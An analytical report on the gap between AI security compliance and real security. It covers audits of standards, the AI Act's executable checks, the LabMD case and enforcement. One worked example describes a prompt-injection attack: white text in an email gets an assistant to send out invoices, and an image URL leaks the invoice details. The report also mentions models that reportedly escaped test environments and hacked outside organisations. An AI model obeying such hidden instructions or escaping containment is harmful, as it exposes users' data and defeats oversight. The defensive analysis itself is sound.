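Compliance staff and security engineers can find different faults in the same AI system because compliance staff check whether the company has followed a rule or framework, while engineers check whether an attacker can get in. An audit of three older US standards found many ways for a fully compliant organisation to remain vulnerable. The main attempt to measure this problem for AI frameworks offers much weaker evidence. Software can now check some of the AI Act's duties, but people still choose the thresholds and the test attacks.

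### One email assistant, two reviews

A compliance review starts with someone listing each obligation, assigning it an owner and collecting evidence that the owner has dealt with it. In an engineering review, the engineers start instead by writing down what an attacker wants and can already do. They then look for the easiest way in, change the design to close it, and attack again.

Suppose a wholesaler with 300 employees gives its sales team an AI assistant that reads incoming email, searches the invoice folder and sends replies. The assistant would usually fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, so the compliance officer works from company policy and a voluntary framework. One item on the officer's checklist is whether the product has protection against prompt injection. The supplier's brochure describes a filter, so the officer files the brochure as evidence and ticks the item. While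 checking other items, the officer finds real problems, such as a contractor who left in March and can still open the sales mailbox.

The engineers assume an attacker who has no password and can only send email. They hide instructions as white text in a fake order. The filter stops their first four wordings but misses the fifth, and the assistant sends ten invoices to an outside address. The engineers then add ordinary software that holds any message to a new address until an employee approves it.

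In the next round, the hidden text contains instructions for the assistant to put an image in the summary it shows the employee and to write the invoice details into the image's web address. When the employee's mail program loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server, although the assistant has sent no email. The engineers block outside images and start a third round.

| Problem | Compliance review | Engineering review |
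|---|---|---|
| A former contractor can still open the mailbox | Found by comparing accounts with the staff list | Missed; the engineers assumed an outsider |
| The contract lets the supplier train models on the company's email | Found | Missed |
| The system deletes logs after 30 days, but company policy requires 90 | Found | Missed |
| Hidden text makes the assistant send out invoices | Missed; the item asked only whether a filter existed | Found in the first round |
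| An image address carries invoice details out | Missed | Found in the second round |

Some of these misses were avoidable. The officer could have required the results of an attack test instead of a description of the filter, and the engineers could have considered attacks by a former insider as well as by a stranger. But it would have been hard to list the image route before someone had found it.

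*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a real chatbot with a similar history. It gives advice in a regulated field and answers 12,000 queries a day. Its owner kept formal documentation and audited the chatbot by hand every quarter, but had never tested it with attacks. When Paul and Nandy tried 200 attacks, 23% extracted the chatbot's confidential instructions and 8% got it to give advice it was supposed to refuse.

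### What perfect compliance leaves open

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) assumed perfect compliance and asked what security problems could remain. Six researchers, averaging 14 years' experience in digital security, audited three US standards line by line, with at least three of them reading each standard. They dropped any issue they couldn't all agree on and rated the rest for probability and severity.

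The researchers found 148 issues and asked four outside experts to judge 49 of them, including nearly all of the most serious. An expert could confirm an issue from experience, say it could plausibly occur elsewhere, or reject it.

| Standard | Controls | Issues found | High or extremely high risk | Experts' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 15 | 17 confirmed, 1 plausible, 2 rejected |
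| Card payments (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 8 | 18 confirmed, 2 plausible |
| Electricity grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 5 | 1 confirmed, 7 plausible, 1 rejected |

The tax rules let technicians restore a system from a backup after a break-in without checking whether the attacker had already infected the backup. The card standard covered only the part of the network that held card data, so a company could pass with no protection on neighboring machines. It also required extra audit checks for companies with automated monitoring, which gave companies worried about their audits a reason not to install it.

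The 36 confirmed issues are good evidence about the tax and card standards but weak evidence about the electricity standard. The electricity expert, who had helped write that family of standards, said that other documents in it covered part of the risk. Auditing only one document will therefore overstate the gap for a company that follows several. On the other hand, the officials who judged the tax rules worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency, which had closed some of the holes with measures the rules didn't require, so another agency could comply without taking those measures.

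The count by Stevens and colleagues shows that passing an audit is weak evidence of safety, especially as all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists. Auditors certified Target as compliant with the payment card standard in September 2013, two months before its huge data breach. The count can't show whether compliance reduces break-ins, because the study did not compare compliant organisations with others.

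The researchers also had trouble getting the flaws fixed. Someone who finds a vulnerability in software can usually report it to the maker and have it catalogued, but none of these standards had a similar reporting process. The researchers tried to reach the tax authority nine times over three months and received only automated replies. The card industry did better, and extended the next version of its standard to cover the whole network.

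About half the issues in the tax rules were in a section copied from old versions of NIST's control catalogue, which NIST had since updated twice. An AI law with controls copied from NIST's new overlays could become outdated in the same way.

### A percentage for AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies a similar method to three AI frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO), and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read the frameworks line by line and listed 136 concerns. Four industry experts reviewed a selection, and a concern passed only if at least three of them supported it.

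The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two ratings. They also sorted the concerns by root cause, such as vague wording or a missing procedure, and calculated four measures.

| Measure | What it calculates | NIST | ICO | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index | Average score per concern, out of 20 | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
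| Root Cause Vulnerability Score | Share of total risk due to one root cause (average shown) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | Each root cause's share of concerns times its share of risk, added up | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Compliance-Security Gap Percentage | Share of concerns rated high or extremely high | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |

The researchers conclude from the last row that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. The list contains only concerns the auditors had about the framework, so the percentage measures how serious they rated those concerns, not what share of AI's dangers the framework misses. A framework with a single serious concern would score 100%, while one with 50 serious concerns and 50 trivial ones would score 50% and look twice as good.

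Two of the other measures are no better. One averages each root cause's share of the total. Those shares always add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of root causes. The auditors sorted the NIST and ICO concerns into four root causes and the ALTAI concerns into three, so the averages are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.33 however large the risks are. The other, the Attack Vector Potential Index, mostly measures how far the concerns cluster under one cause. ALTAI scores highest because 19 of its 28 concerns are under-defined procedures. A framework with only two concerns, both under-defined procedures, would get the maximum score of 1.

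The paper also gives conflicting figures for the NIST gap, 69.23% in the results and 56.41% in the discussion. The counts of high and extremely high concerns in each framework's section work out to 63% for NIST, 63% for the ICO toolkit and 61% for ALTAI, which almost eliminates the differences between the frameworks.

The scores are subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. They had to estimate how often something would go wrong, and how badly, from a document that applies to thousands of different systems. A concern they judged "occasional" (3) and "moderate" (2) scores 6, but it would score 12 if they had judged it one step worse on each scale. The five auditors agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied the scales consistently. Some of the examples aren't security failures, such as Britain's 2020 algorithm for predicting exam grades, which caused an outcry although nobody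 had attacked it.

The researchers concede that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI exist to safeguard rights or promote trustworthy AI, not to impose strict security controls, and they don't claim that either fails at its own task. They object that companies use such frameworks as security guides. That would be a mistake, though the study doesn't measure how many companies make it. The audit's examples of wording are more useful than its percentages. NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, and ALTAI refers to "state-of-the-art" data protection. The wholesaler's compliance officer would struggle to derive a rule about sending invoices to new addresses from either phrase.

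### Whether language models can meet security norms

In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (December 2025), Ludvigsen argues that the problem lies in the technology as well as the paperwork. The paper sets out five norms of good security practice: not relying on secrecy, following best practice, aiming for the state of the art, understanding every component, and being available when needed. Language models give wrong answers unpredictably, and nobody can fully trace why. Ludvigsen concludes that models used to write or run security systems cannot satisfy these norms or the EU laws that reflect them, including the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2, the directive on the security of essential services.

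The argument about secrecy is the weakest, because an opaque system need not be secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Ludvigsen treats the opacity of language models as a breach of this principle, but anyone can download an open model and inspect every number in it without being able to explain its answers. A company does violate the principle if its filter works only while attackers don't know how it behaves, and adaptive attacks have beaten most published filters.

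Ludvigsen also holds that an error rate above a couple of percent is unacceptable in a system that handles thousands of requests per second. At 1,000 requests per second, a 2% error rate means 20 mistakes a second, which would be disastrous if the model alone decided whom to let in. It matters much less if the model only sorts alerts for an analyst, or if ordinary software limits what a mistake can do. Ludvigsen accepts that surrounding systems can help, which weakens the legal conclusion, because Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of security, not perfect answers, and applies to the whole system, including any software that limits the model.

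Some of the evidence is also out of date. The cited studies of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, are from 2022 and 2023, and Ludvigsen describes the use of language models in deployed security as still theoretical. Models now often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and companies use them to find large numbers of security flaws.

The norm that engineers should understand every component is harder to dismiss. When the filter stops four wordings of an instruction but the wholesaler's assistant obeys a fifth, nobody at the company can say exactly why, so nobody can correct the cause as a programmer would correct a faulty line of code. Ludvigsen prefers symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules and behaves predictably. Such software would be poor at interpreting customers' emails, but it could enforce the rule about new addresses. A law could therefore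 prohibit essential security checks from depending on a language model's answer, without banning the model from the product.

### The case for lists

Defenders of compliance frameworks rarely claim that a checklist is enough. In *Does IT compliance mean good cybersecurity?*, Lynch (2018) quotes Dan Medina of the security company Glasswall Solutions, who called NIST's standards a great step but thought that anyone still working from the checklists should be well past them. Many organisations aren't, such as a dental practice with 12 employees, which has nobody who can model an attacker but can follow a checklist to switch on multi-factor authentication and close the accounts of people who leave.

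Organisations with specialists tend to treat the compliance list as a minimum. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Above and Beyond*, surveyed 40 security professionals in US essential services. Only 10 thought compliance programmes were sufficient even for baseline security, and 37 said their organisations had added their own measures. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and social media, so they probably heard less from firms that do the minimum, which may have no security beyond what the list requires.

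Rules also help security managers get funding. The maximum fine under the electricity standards is $1 million a day, and Duke Energy received a $10 million fine for 127 violations, according to *Compliance Cautions*. One organisation in that study had assigned 10% of its workforce solely to compliance. But some of this effort goes into paperwork. New York's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one inspection under the tax rules.

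Ohio instead rewards businesses that implement appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A 2018 state law, which Choi (2025) describes in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, shields these businesses from liability for data breaches. This gives firms a reason to spend money on security even if they are never inspected.

It is hard to tell what the framework requires. It calls for authentication in proportion to risk, and *Above and Beyond* could not determine whether multi-factor authentication went beyond that. A firm without multi-factor authentication might therefore claim the shield, and a court would have to decide whether a password was enough. A list of named controls would be clearer for small firms to follow and easier for courts to apply.

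Firms without lawyers can now use free online tools meant to explain the AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. One tool received an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Ten of the 12 covered the classification of high-risk systems, but only four covered Article 15, which contains the security duty.

Tao and colleagues also ran six scenarios through eight of the tools. In an average report, 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some hedging is proper, because how the law applies depends on facts the tool doesn't know. More worryingly, an average of 84% of the sentences with words like "must" or "should" gave no practical instruction. They typically restated a duty. A small developer could learn from such a report that its product needs cybersecurity, but not what to build.

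### Writing the AI Act as executable checks

Programmers already run automated tests before releasing software, and a failed test can block the release. Paul and Nandy apply this practice to Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act with 43 checks, each of which passes or fails and leaves a record linked to the relevant article.

Such checks detect changes well. The advisory chatbot in the study drew its answers from a collection of 84,000 documents, which the company rebuilt every week. Over three rebuilds, the chatbot's rate of false answers on a fixed set of questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. Nobody reassessed the system, because the model hadn't changed. One of the checks compares a hash of the collection with the hash recorded at the last assessment, and it detected the first rebuild. A mismatch can't show whether a rebuild did any harm, but it alerts someone to review the system.

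A manual audit had confirmed eight issues in the chatbot. The automated checks found the same eight with 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures. The result is promising, but Paul and Nandy tested their own checks on only two systems and do not report how many false alarms the checks raised.

The Act's vaguer words need a number before software can check them. For resistance to attack, Paul and Nandy calculate the pass mark as

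*T* = max(*F*, *B* − *d*)

where *B* is the share of attacks that the provider's documentation claims the system resists, *d* is the drop the provider is willing to tolerate, and *F* is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or, in future, a harmonised standard. If a provider claims 96%, tolerates a drop of 4 points and faces a minimum of 90%, the system must resist 92% of the attacks. If the provider claims only 80%, the minimum applies and the pass mark falls to 90%.

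So a provider can lower its own pass mark by claiming less, and only the minimum limits how far. No harmonised standard yet sets that minimum, and the draft standard may not either. For now, providers largely set their own pass marks, though the formula makes the choice visible, so an assessor can challenge it. Even a high pass mark against a fixed set of 200 attacks gives little protection against an attacker who adapts.

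In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) add 16 fields for AI to OSCAL, a NIST format that the US government requires for the security authorisation of cloud services. One field records the justification for each threshold, which makes such choices easier to inspect. Their software also records hashes of the data and the model and lists the software components used, which would help investigate suspected tampering. The researchers tested the software on credit scoring and medical scans, not on language models, and the lead author founded the company that develops it.

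A precise threshold can hide a lot of judgement, as the paper's credit-scoring test shows. The test compares how often different groups receive a favourable result. The ratio between the sexes must be above 0.80, a figure taken from a 1978 US employment guideline, while the ratio between age groups need only be above 0.50. Someone has to defend both numbers and the use of a US employment guideline for European credit. The measurement can also be uncertain. The paper gives the ratio between the sexes as 0.818 in one place, which passes, and 0.787 in another, which would fail.

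For the wholesaler's assistant, the most useful checks would come from the two reviews. Every night, a script could send the assistant the fake order with the white text and raise an alarm if an invoice left without approval. Other scripts could confirm that outside images stay blocked and compare the mailbox's users with the current staff list. These checks would show whether an update had reopened a known hole. They would not show whether employees read messages before approving them, or reveal an attack route that nobody had thought to test. The company would still have to decide whether an assistant that reads strangers' email should have access to the invoice folder.

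## How compliance is checked and enforced

Inspectors can check quite reliably whether a company has installed a particular control, such as encryption, but they can judge only roughly whether its overall security is adequate. This also became a legal problem in the United States in 2018, when a court refused to enforce an order that demanded "reasonable" security without specifying what the company had to do. Enforcement against AI developers has barely begun. The EU has had the power to fine them since August 2026, but by early December it had only sent them requests for information.

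### What an inspector can observe

A regulator cannot observe security directly and has to infer it from evidence. The table ranks five kinds of evidence, starting with the kind an insecure company could most easily produce. It uses the example of a developer that claims nobody can copy its model weights without a second person's approval.

| Evidence | What it would show | How an insecure developer could still pass |
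|---|---|---|
| Documents | The company has a written rule on two-person approval | Write the rule and never build the control |
| Configuration records | The approval setting was on when someone exported the record | Switch the setting on for the audit, or export records only from compliant servers |
| Logs | Two people approved every recorded copy over the past year | Appoint an approver who accepts everything, or leave some copying routes unlogged |
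| Test results | A copy attempted with a single login failed | Leave open the routes that the test didn't try |
| Attack by hired testers | A skilled team failed to get the weights in the time allowed | Hire a weak team, or forbid it to deceive staff or enter buildings |

The ranking assumes that the inspector chooses the test. If the developer chooses it, a test result may be little better as evidence than a document, because a fixed list of known attacks is easy to pass. An inspector can also learn more from logs than the table indicates. If one approver accepted 400 requests in a year, each within three seconds, an inspector could infer that the approver wasn't reading them.

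The cost rises in roughly the same order. One official can read a security policy in an afternoon, but an attack on the scale that the EU's Code of Practice describes can cost up to €1 million. A regulator with a small staff will therefore tend to rely on the evidence that is easiest to fake.

### Why 59 systems can be enough

When a control is either present or absent, an auditor can learn a lot from a small sample. For example, a developer might have 2,000 servers that store model weights, all supposedly encrypted. The auditor picks 59 at random and finds that every one is encrypted.

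An auditor who picks 59 servers at random and finds all of them encrypted can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the servers lack encryption. If 5% lacked it, each pick would have a 95% chance of landing on an encrypted server, so the chance of 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The chance would be lower still if more servers lacked encryption. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because 0.95⁵⁸ is about 5.1%. In general, to show with 95% confidence that the share of failures is below *p*, the auditor must check at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) systems and find no failures.

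The sample size hardly depends on the number of servers. A developer with 200,000 servers would need a sample of 59, and one with 100 would need 45. An auditor who wants to allow one failure must decide this before starting and sample 93 servers. Replacing an unencrypted server in the sample with another makes the result unreliable.

For model weights, 5% is a high limit, because the clean sample is consistent with 99 unencrypted servers and a thief needs only one. The auditor would have to check 299 servers to lower the limit to 1%, and 1,900 to have a 95% chance of finding a single unencrypted server. It makes more sense to have software query every server and to use the sample to check that the software reports correctly. Both methods also depend on a complete list, since neither would detect an unregistered copy of the weights.

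This reasoning fails for resistance to an adaptive attacker. Suppose an AI assistant resists all 59 malicious emails that an auditor sends it. The calculation would apply only if the emails were a random sample of all the attacks the assistant will ever face, and nobody has a list of those attacks to sample from. Real attacks aren't random either, because an attacker keeps searching for a wording that works and can then reuse it. Testing 59 copies of the assistant would not help much, because they all run the same model and an email that works on one will probably work on the others. To learn how well the assistant resists such attackers, the auditor has to hire people to attack it.

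### An order that a court refused to enforce

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, polices data security under a law against unfair business practices. Its best-known defeat was against LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer.

In about 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music files, on the LabMD billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager shared the whole documents folder, which from July 2007 to May 2008 held a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people, including Social Security numbers. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file in February 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that other people were searching for the file. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to get a copy.

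LabMD would have done well in a review of documents. It had a compliance programme, staff training, firewalls, network monitoring, access controls and a policy that the installation violated, but its computers did not block the installation.

The FTC's 2013 complaint against LabMD listed many security measures the company had failed to take. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the agency had not proved substantial injury to consumers. In 2016 the commissioners reversed that decision and ordered LabMD, which had already stopped operating, to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order was to last at least 20 years.

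The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* in June 2018. Writing for the court, Judge Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that negligent security could be an unfair practice, but found the order too unclear to enforce. A company that violated it risked a penalty of up to $41,484 a day, so the company had to be able to tell what the order required.

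Tjoflat imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order by telling a judge that LabMD's programme lacks some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need *x*, and the FTC's equally qualified expert disagrees. The order gives the judge no basis for choosing between them, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence. If the judge required *x* anyway, the FTC could return to ask for *y* and then *z*, and the court would end up managing the company's security.

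Tjoflat also described an order that could have worked. If the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have told LabMD to "eliminate the possibility that employees could install unauthorized programs". LabMD could have complied by removing employees' installation rights or by allowing only approved programs to run. An inspector could have tested compliance by logging in as an ordinary employee and trying to install an unauthorized program.

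So the decision requires an order to contain something a judge can check, either a named control or a narrow result that an inspector can observe. Where no such result exists, the regulator has to name controls. For example, it could avoid another dispute between experts over whether model weights are protected "adequately" by requiring encryption, with the keys kept in separate hardware. For prompt injection, the regulator has no reliable filter to name, but it could order limits on what a particular assistant may do.

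The decision binds federal courts in only three states, although a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a national AI developer could choose to appeal in this circuit. The decision also concerns orders backed by penalties. Courts routinely decide whether someone took reasonable care when they award damages after an accident, and a legislature can still require reasonable security. But an agency order that directs a company's future conduct has to be more specific.

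### How the FTC rewrote its orders

The FTC said in January 2020 that it had strengthened its data security orders, partly because of the LabMD decision. Seven orders from 2019, against companies including the credit bureau Equifax and the router maker D-Link, still required a comprehensive security programme, but also specific safeguards against the problems in each complaint, such as access controls, encryption and systems for installing software updates.

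One of the seven companies was i-Dressup, a games site for children. According to Fenwick's *FTC Toughening Stance on Data Security*, the agency alleged that the site stored personal information in clear text and didn't monitor its logs, and that a hacker accessed the data of more than 2 million users. Experts could disagree about whether such a site had a reasonable security programme, but an assessor can open the database and see whether the data is encrypted.

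The new orders also made outside assessments stricter. Assessors must support their conclusions with evidence, including independent samples, employee interviews and document reviews. They must keep their working papers, and the FTC decides every two years whether to reapprove each assessor. A senior officer of the company must certify compliance every year. The FTC hopes this will make managers gather the facts for themselves, and it cites a study that linked having a technology executive in top management to a 35% lower probability of reported breaches. The study is weak evidence for the orders, because companies that promote such executives may already have taken security more seriously.

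Lawyers disagreed about whether the changes had solved the problem. Boshell, in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*, wrote that the decision cast doubt on the agency's existing orders. *New and improved*, an article on a University of North Carolina law journal site, discussed whether the later orders would survive a challenge, and Meal, Visser and colleagues (2020) stated their view in the title *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved*. The doubts are reasonable, since the general clause in the new orders resembles the one that the court rejected. But a judge who struck out that clause could still enforce a requirement to encrypt. Companies agree to such orders in settlements, so courts rarely test them.

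Specific orders can also become outdated. The FTC's complaint faulted LabMD for, among other things, not making users change their passwords periodically, but NIST has advised against routine password changes since 2017. An order from 2016 that required such changes would remain in force for another ten years.

### Licensed private auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would leave much of the checking to private auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license them, and every large frontier developer would have to hire one. According to the summary from Representative Trahan's office, the auditor would verify that the developer follows its published framework, judge whether the framework is adequate, and report to the Center. It could refer violations to the US Attorney General or to state attorneys general who have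 asked for them.

Fines could reach $1 million a day, which is enough to change a developer's decision. In the earlier example of two-person approval, the fine had to exceed $20 million to make the control worth installing. At the maximum rate, fines would exceed that figure in three weeks. But under the framework duty, the developer would be in violation only if it had promised two-person approval.

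The developer would choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor that found fault might lose a client. To counter this, the draft lets the Center revoke an auditor's licence for a serious lack of independence or for obsolete methods. It also shields auditors from claims over losses caused by models they have audited. This immunity may be necessary to attract firms to a market where one claim could bankrupt them, but it removes one reason to be careful. The FTC's orders are stricter, because the agency approves each assessor.

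The summary gives no interval between audits. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which also relies on outside auditors, proposes an audit every year. An annual audit may be enough for data-centre access, which changes slowly. It is too infrequent for an AI assistant whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months, unless each replacement also triggers new tests.

A more basic objection is that a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today", as Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's blueprint written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan adds that many of the necessary methods don't exist either, and warns that Congress could displace state laws at once and then wait years for the federal system to function. The same could happen under the draft Act, whose ban on state laws would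 expire three years after enactment, possibly before the licensed auditors had much experience.

The objection about methods is strong for risks such as a loss of human control over AI, which nobody has an accepted way to measure. It also applies to the draft's requirement that auditors judge whether the level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. It is much weaker for ordinary security controls. Assessors have for years checked encryption and access controls for the payment card industry and government cloud services, and they could check a short list of named controls on model weights without new evaluation methods.

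Khan suggests that government employees could do the assessments instead. Private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to handle, as with cloud services, but there are only about five frontier developers. Officials would have no client to please and could use classified information about attackers. However, the government would have to recruit many of them from the developers themselves and compete with their salaries. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Khan expects the shortage of experts to be a tighter constraint than computing power. The companies that signed the White House pledge have a December deadline, so they have to choose from the firms that exist now.

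### Enforcement in the EU

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A spokesperson said in September that it can also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

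The AI Office began by sending model providers formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August and adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which contains the duty of adequate cybersecurity. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, is probably the better source for the date. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so an employee could report problems that the company's documents would not show, such as an approval step that nobody uses.

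The first serious case concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the Euronews report *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

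Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) found similar doubts among legal experts in September, after Google reported an incident of the same kind. The answer could also matter for the theft of weights, because a thief could take a finished model during the weeks or months that a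 developer may hold it before release.

So far, the AI Office appears to have relied mainly on documents and written answers, which are the easiest evidence for a company with weak security to produce. Its power to evaluate models would help it check some things, such as how a model responds to hidden instructions, but would be much less useful for checking the protection of weights, which depends on the company's servers, staff and buildings.

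### Enforcement in the United States

Among the states, only California can enforce a law on frontier developers before 2027. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, how hard a case about weight security would be depends on what the developer promised. If it promised two-person approval, an approval log might settle the case, but a vague promise could lead to the contest between experts that Tjoflat described.

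Under the draft Great American AI Act, state attorneys general could seek injunctions to enforce the federal rules. A separate proposal introduced by Senators Schatz and Warner in September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

The FTC can investigate AI companies' safeguards under existing consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. These requests for evidence don't establish that any company broke the law.

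The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, including the power it used against LabMD. A deception case would avoid much of the argument about reasonable security. If a company told customers that its staff could not read their conversations when staff could, the FTC would only have to show that the statement was false and mattered to customers. In an unfairness case, the agency would have to specify what the company must do differently. A settlement of such a case that required encrypted weights and two-person approval would make technical controls compulsory for one developer without new legislation.

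## What happened when regulators required specific controls

A rule that names a security control can get more organisations to adopt it, but researchers have rarely shown that fewer break-ins follow. The evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, because no AI security law has been in force long enough for anyone to measure its effects. The most promising results come from a US directive that sets deadlines for fixing flaws attackers already use. The clearest failures were rules with requirements that experts later rejected or that the regulated equipment could not meet.

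### Which controls reduce break-ins

A mandate can help only if the control works. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academia, that compared organisations' controls with the harm they suffered, such as an insurance claim or an infected network. The studies measured too many different things to average their results, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

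The review found two such controls: reducing the attack surface (the parts of a network an attacker can reach), for example by closing unused ports, and installing security patches quickly. One insurer in the review found that customers with a single unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to file a claim, and that customers running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to file one.

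The broker Marsh compared organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. It tested eleven controls, including these six.

| Control | Factor by which a claim was less likely |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down unneeded functions) | 5.58 |
| Tight management of administrators' accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of laptops, servers and other devices | 2.23 |
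| Staff training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, ranked last of the eleven controls. This is puzzling because it does extremely well in studies of individual accounts.

Microsoft staff wrote the best-known of these studies, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023). It examined business accounts on Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022. Microsoft doesn't learn of every break-in, since many victims simply change their passwords. Specialists therefore reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and counted those that attackers had taken over. The researchers then estimated what share of all takeovers this count represented and scaled it up. For accounts with multi-factor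 authentication, 1,525 confirmed takeovers became an estimated 59,414.

By this method, attackers took over 1.0071% of accounts without multi-factor authentication and 0.0079% of accounts with it, so the risk was 99.2% lower with the control (1 − 0.0079/1.0071). The paper also reports that more than 99.99% of accounts with the control stayed secure, which is less impressive than it sounds, because about 99% of accounts without it did too.

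The comparison was observational, and organisations that switch on multi-factor authentication may also be more careful in other ways. Microsoft also sells the product it was evaluating. A second test in the paper partly avoids the first problem. It covered 7,861 protected accounts whose passwords had leaked and where attackers had tried to use them. The second factor stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's app in just under 1%.

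Arithmetic can explain much of the difference between Microsoft's result and Marsh's. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts and an attacker needs only one. If Microsoft's rates applied and each account's risk were independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 8% with multi-factor authentication on every account. If the company had missed 50 accounts, the chance would be 44%, but it could still truthfully tell an insurer that it used multi-factor authentication.

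Results also depend on the type of attacker. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which extra login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks. Marsh's clients may have included more companies that skilled attackers targeted.

Most of the studies in the review also have trouble separating the effect of a control from the effect of the type of organisation that adopts it. In one, ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom less often than victims without it (69% against 81%). Multi-factor authentication does not restore encrypted files, so the likely explanation is that well-run organisations had both this control and better means of recovery. The bias can also make controls look less effective than they are. Financial firms buy the best controls but still suffer many attacks because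 they have more to steal. Woods and Böhme likewise warn in *SoK* that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm can produce spurious results.

Woods and Seymour conclude that mandates for specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk, because how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. The evidence for that reason is good, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the evidence compares firms with and without a control, not firms with and without a legal duty to have one. A law can also specify how to implement a control. For example, it could require multi-factor authentication on every account that can reach a given system, and an inspector could then look for accounts the company missed.

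The review contains little evidence on the controls that matter most for model weights. Researchers mostly study what they can scan from the internet or ask about in a questionnaire, and Woods and Seymour report no results for two-person approval or limits on outgoing data.

### Deadlines for flaws that attackers already use

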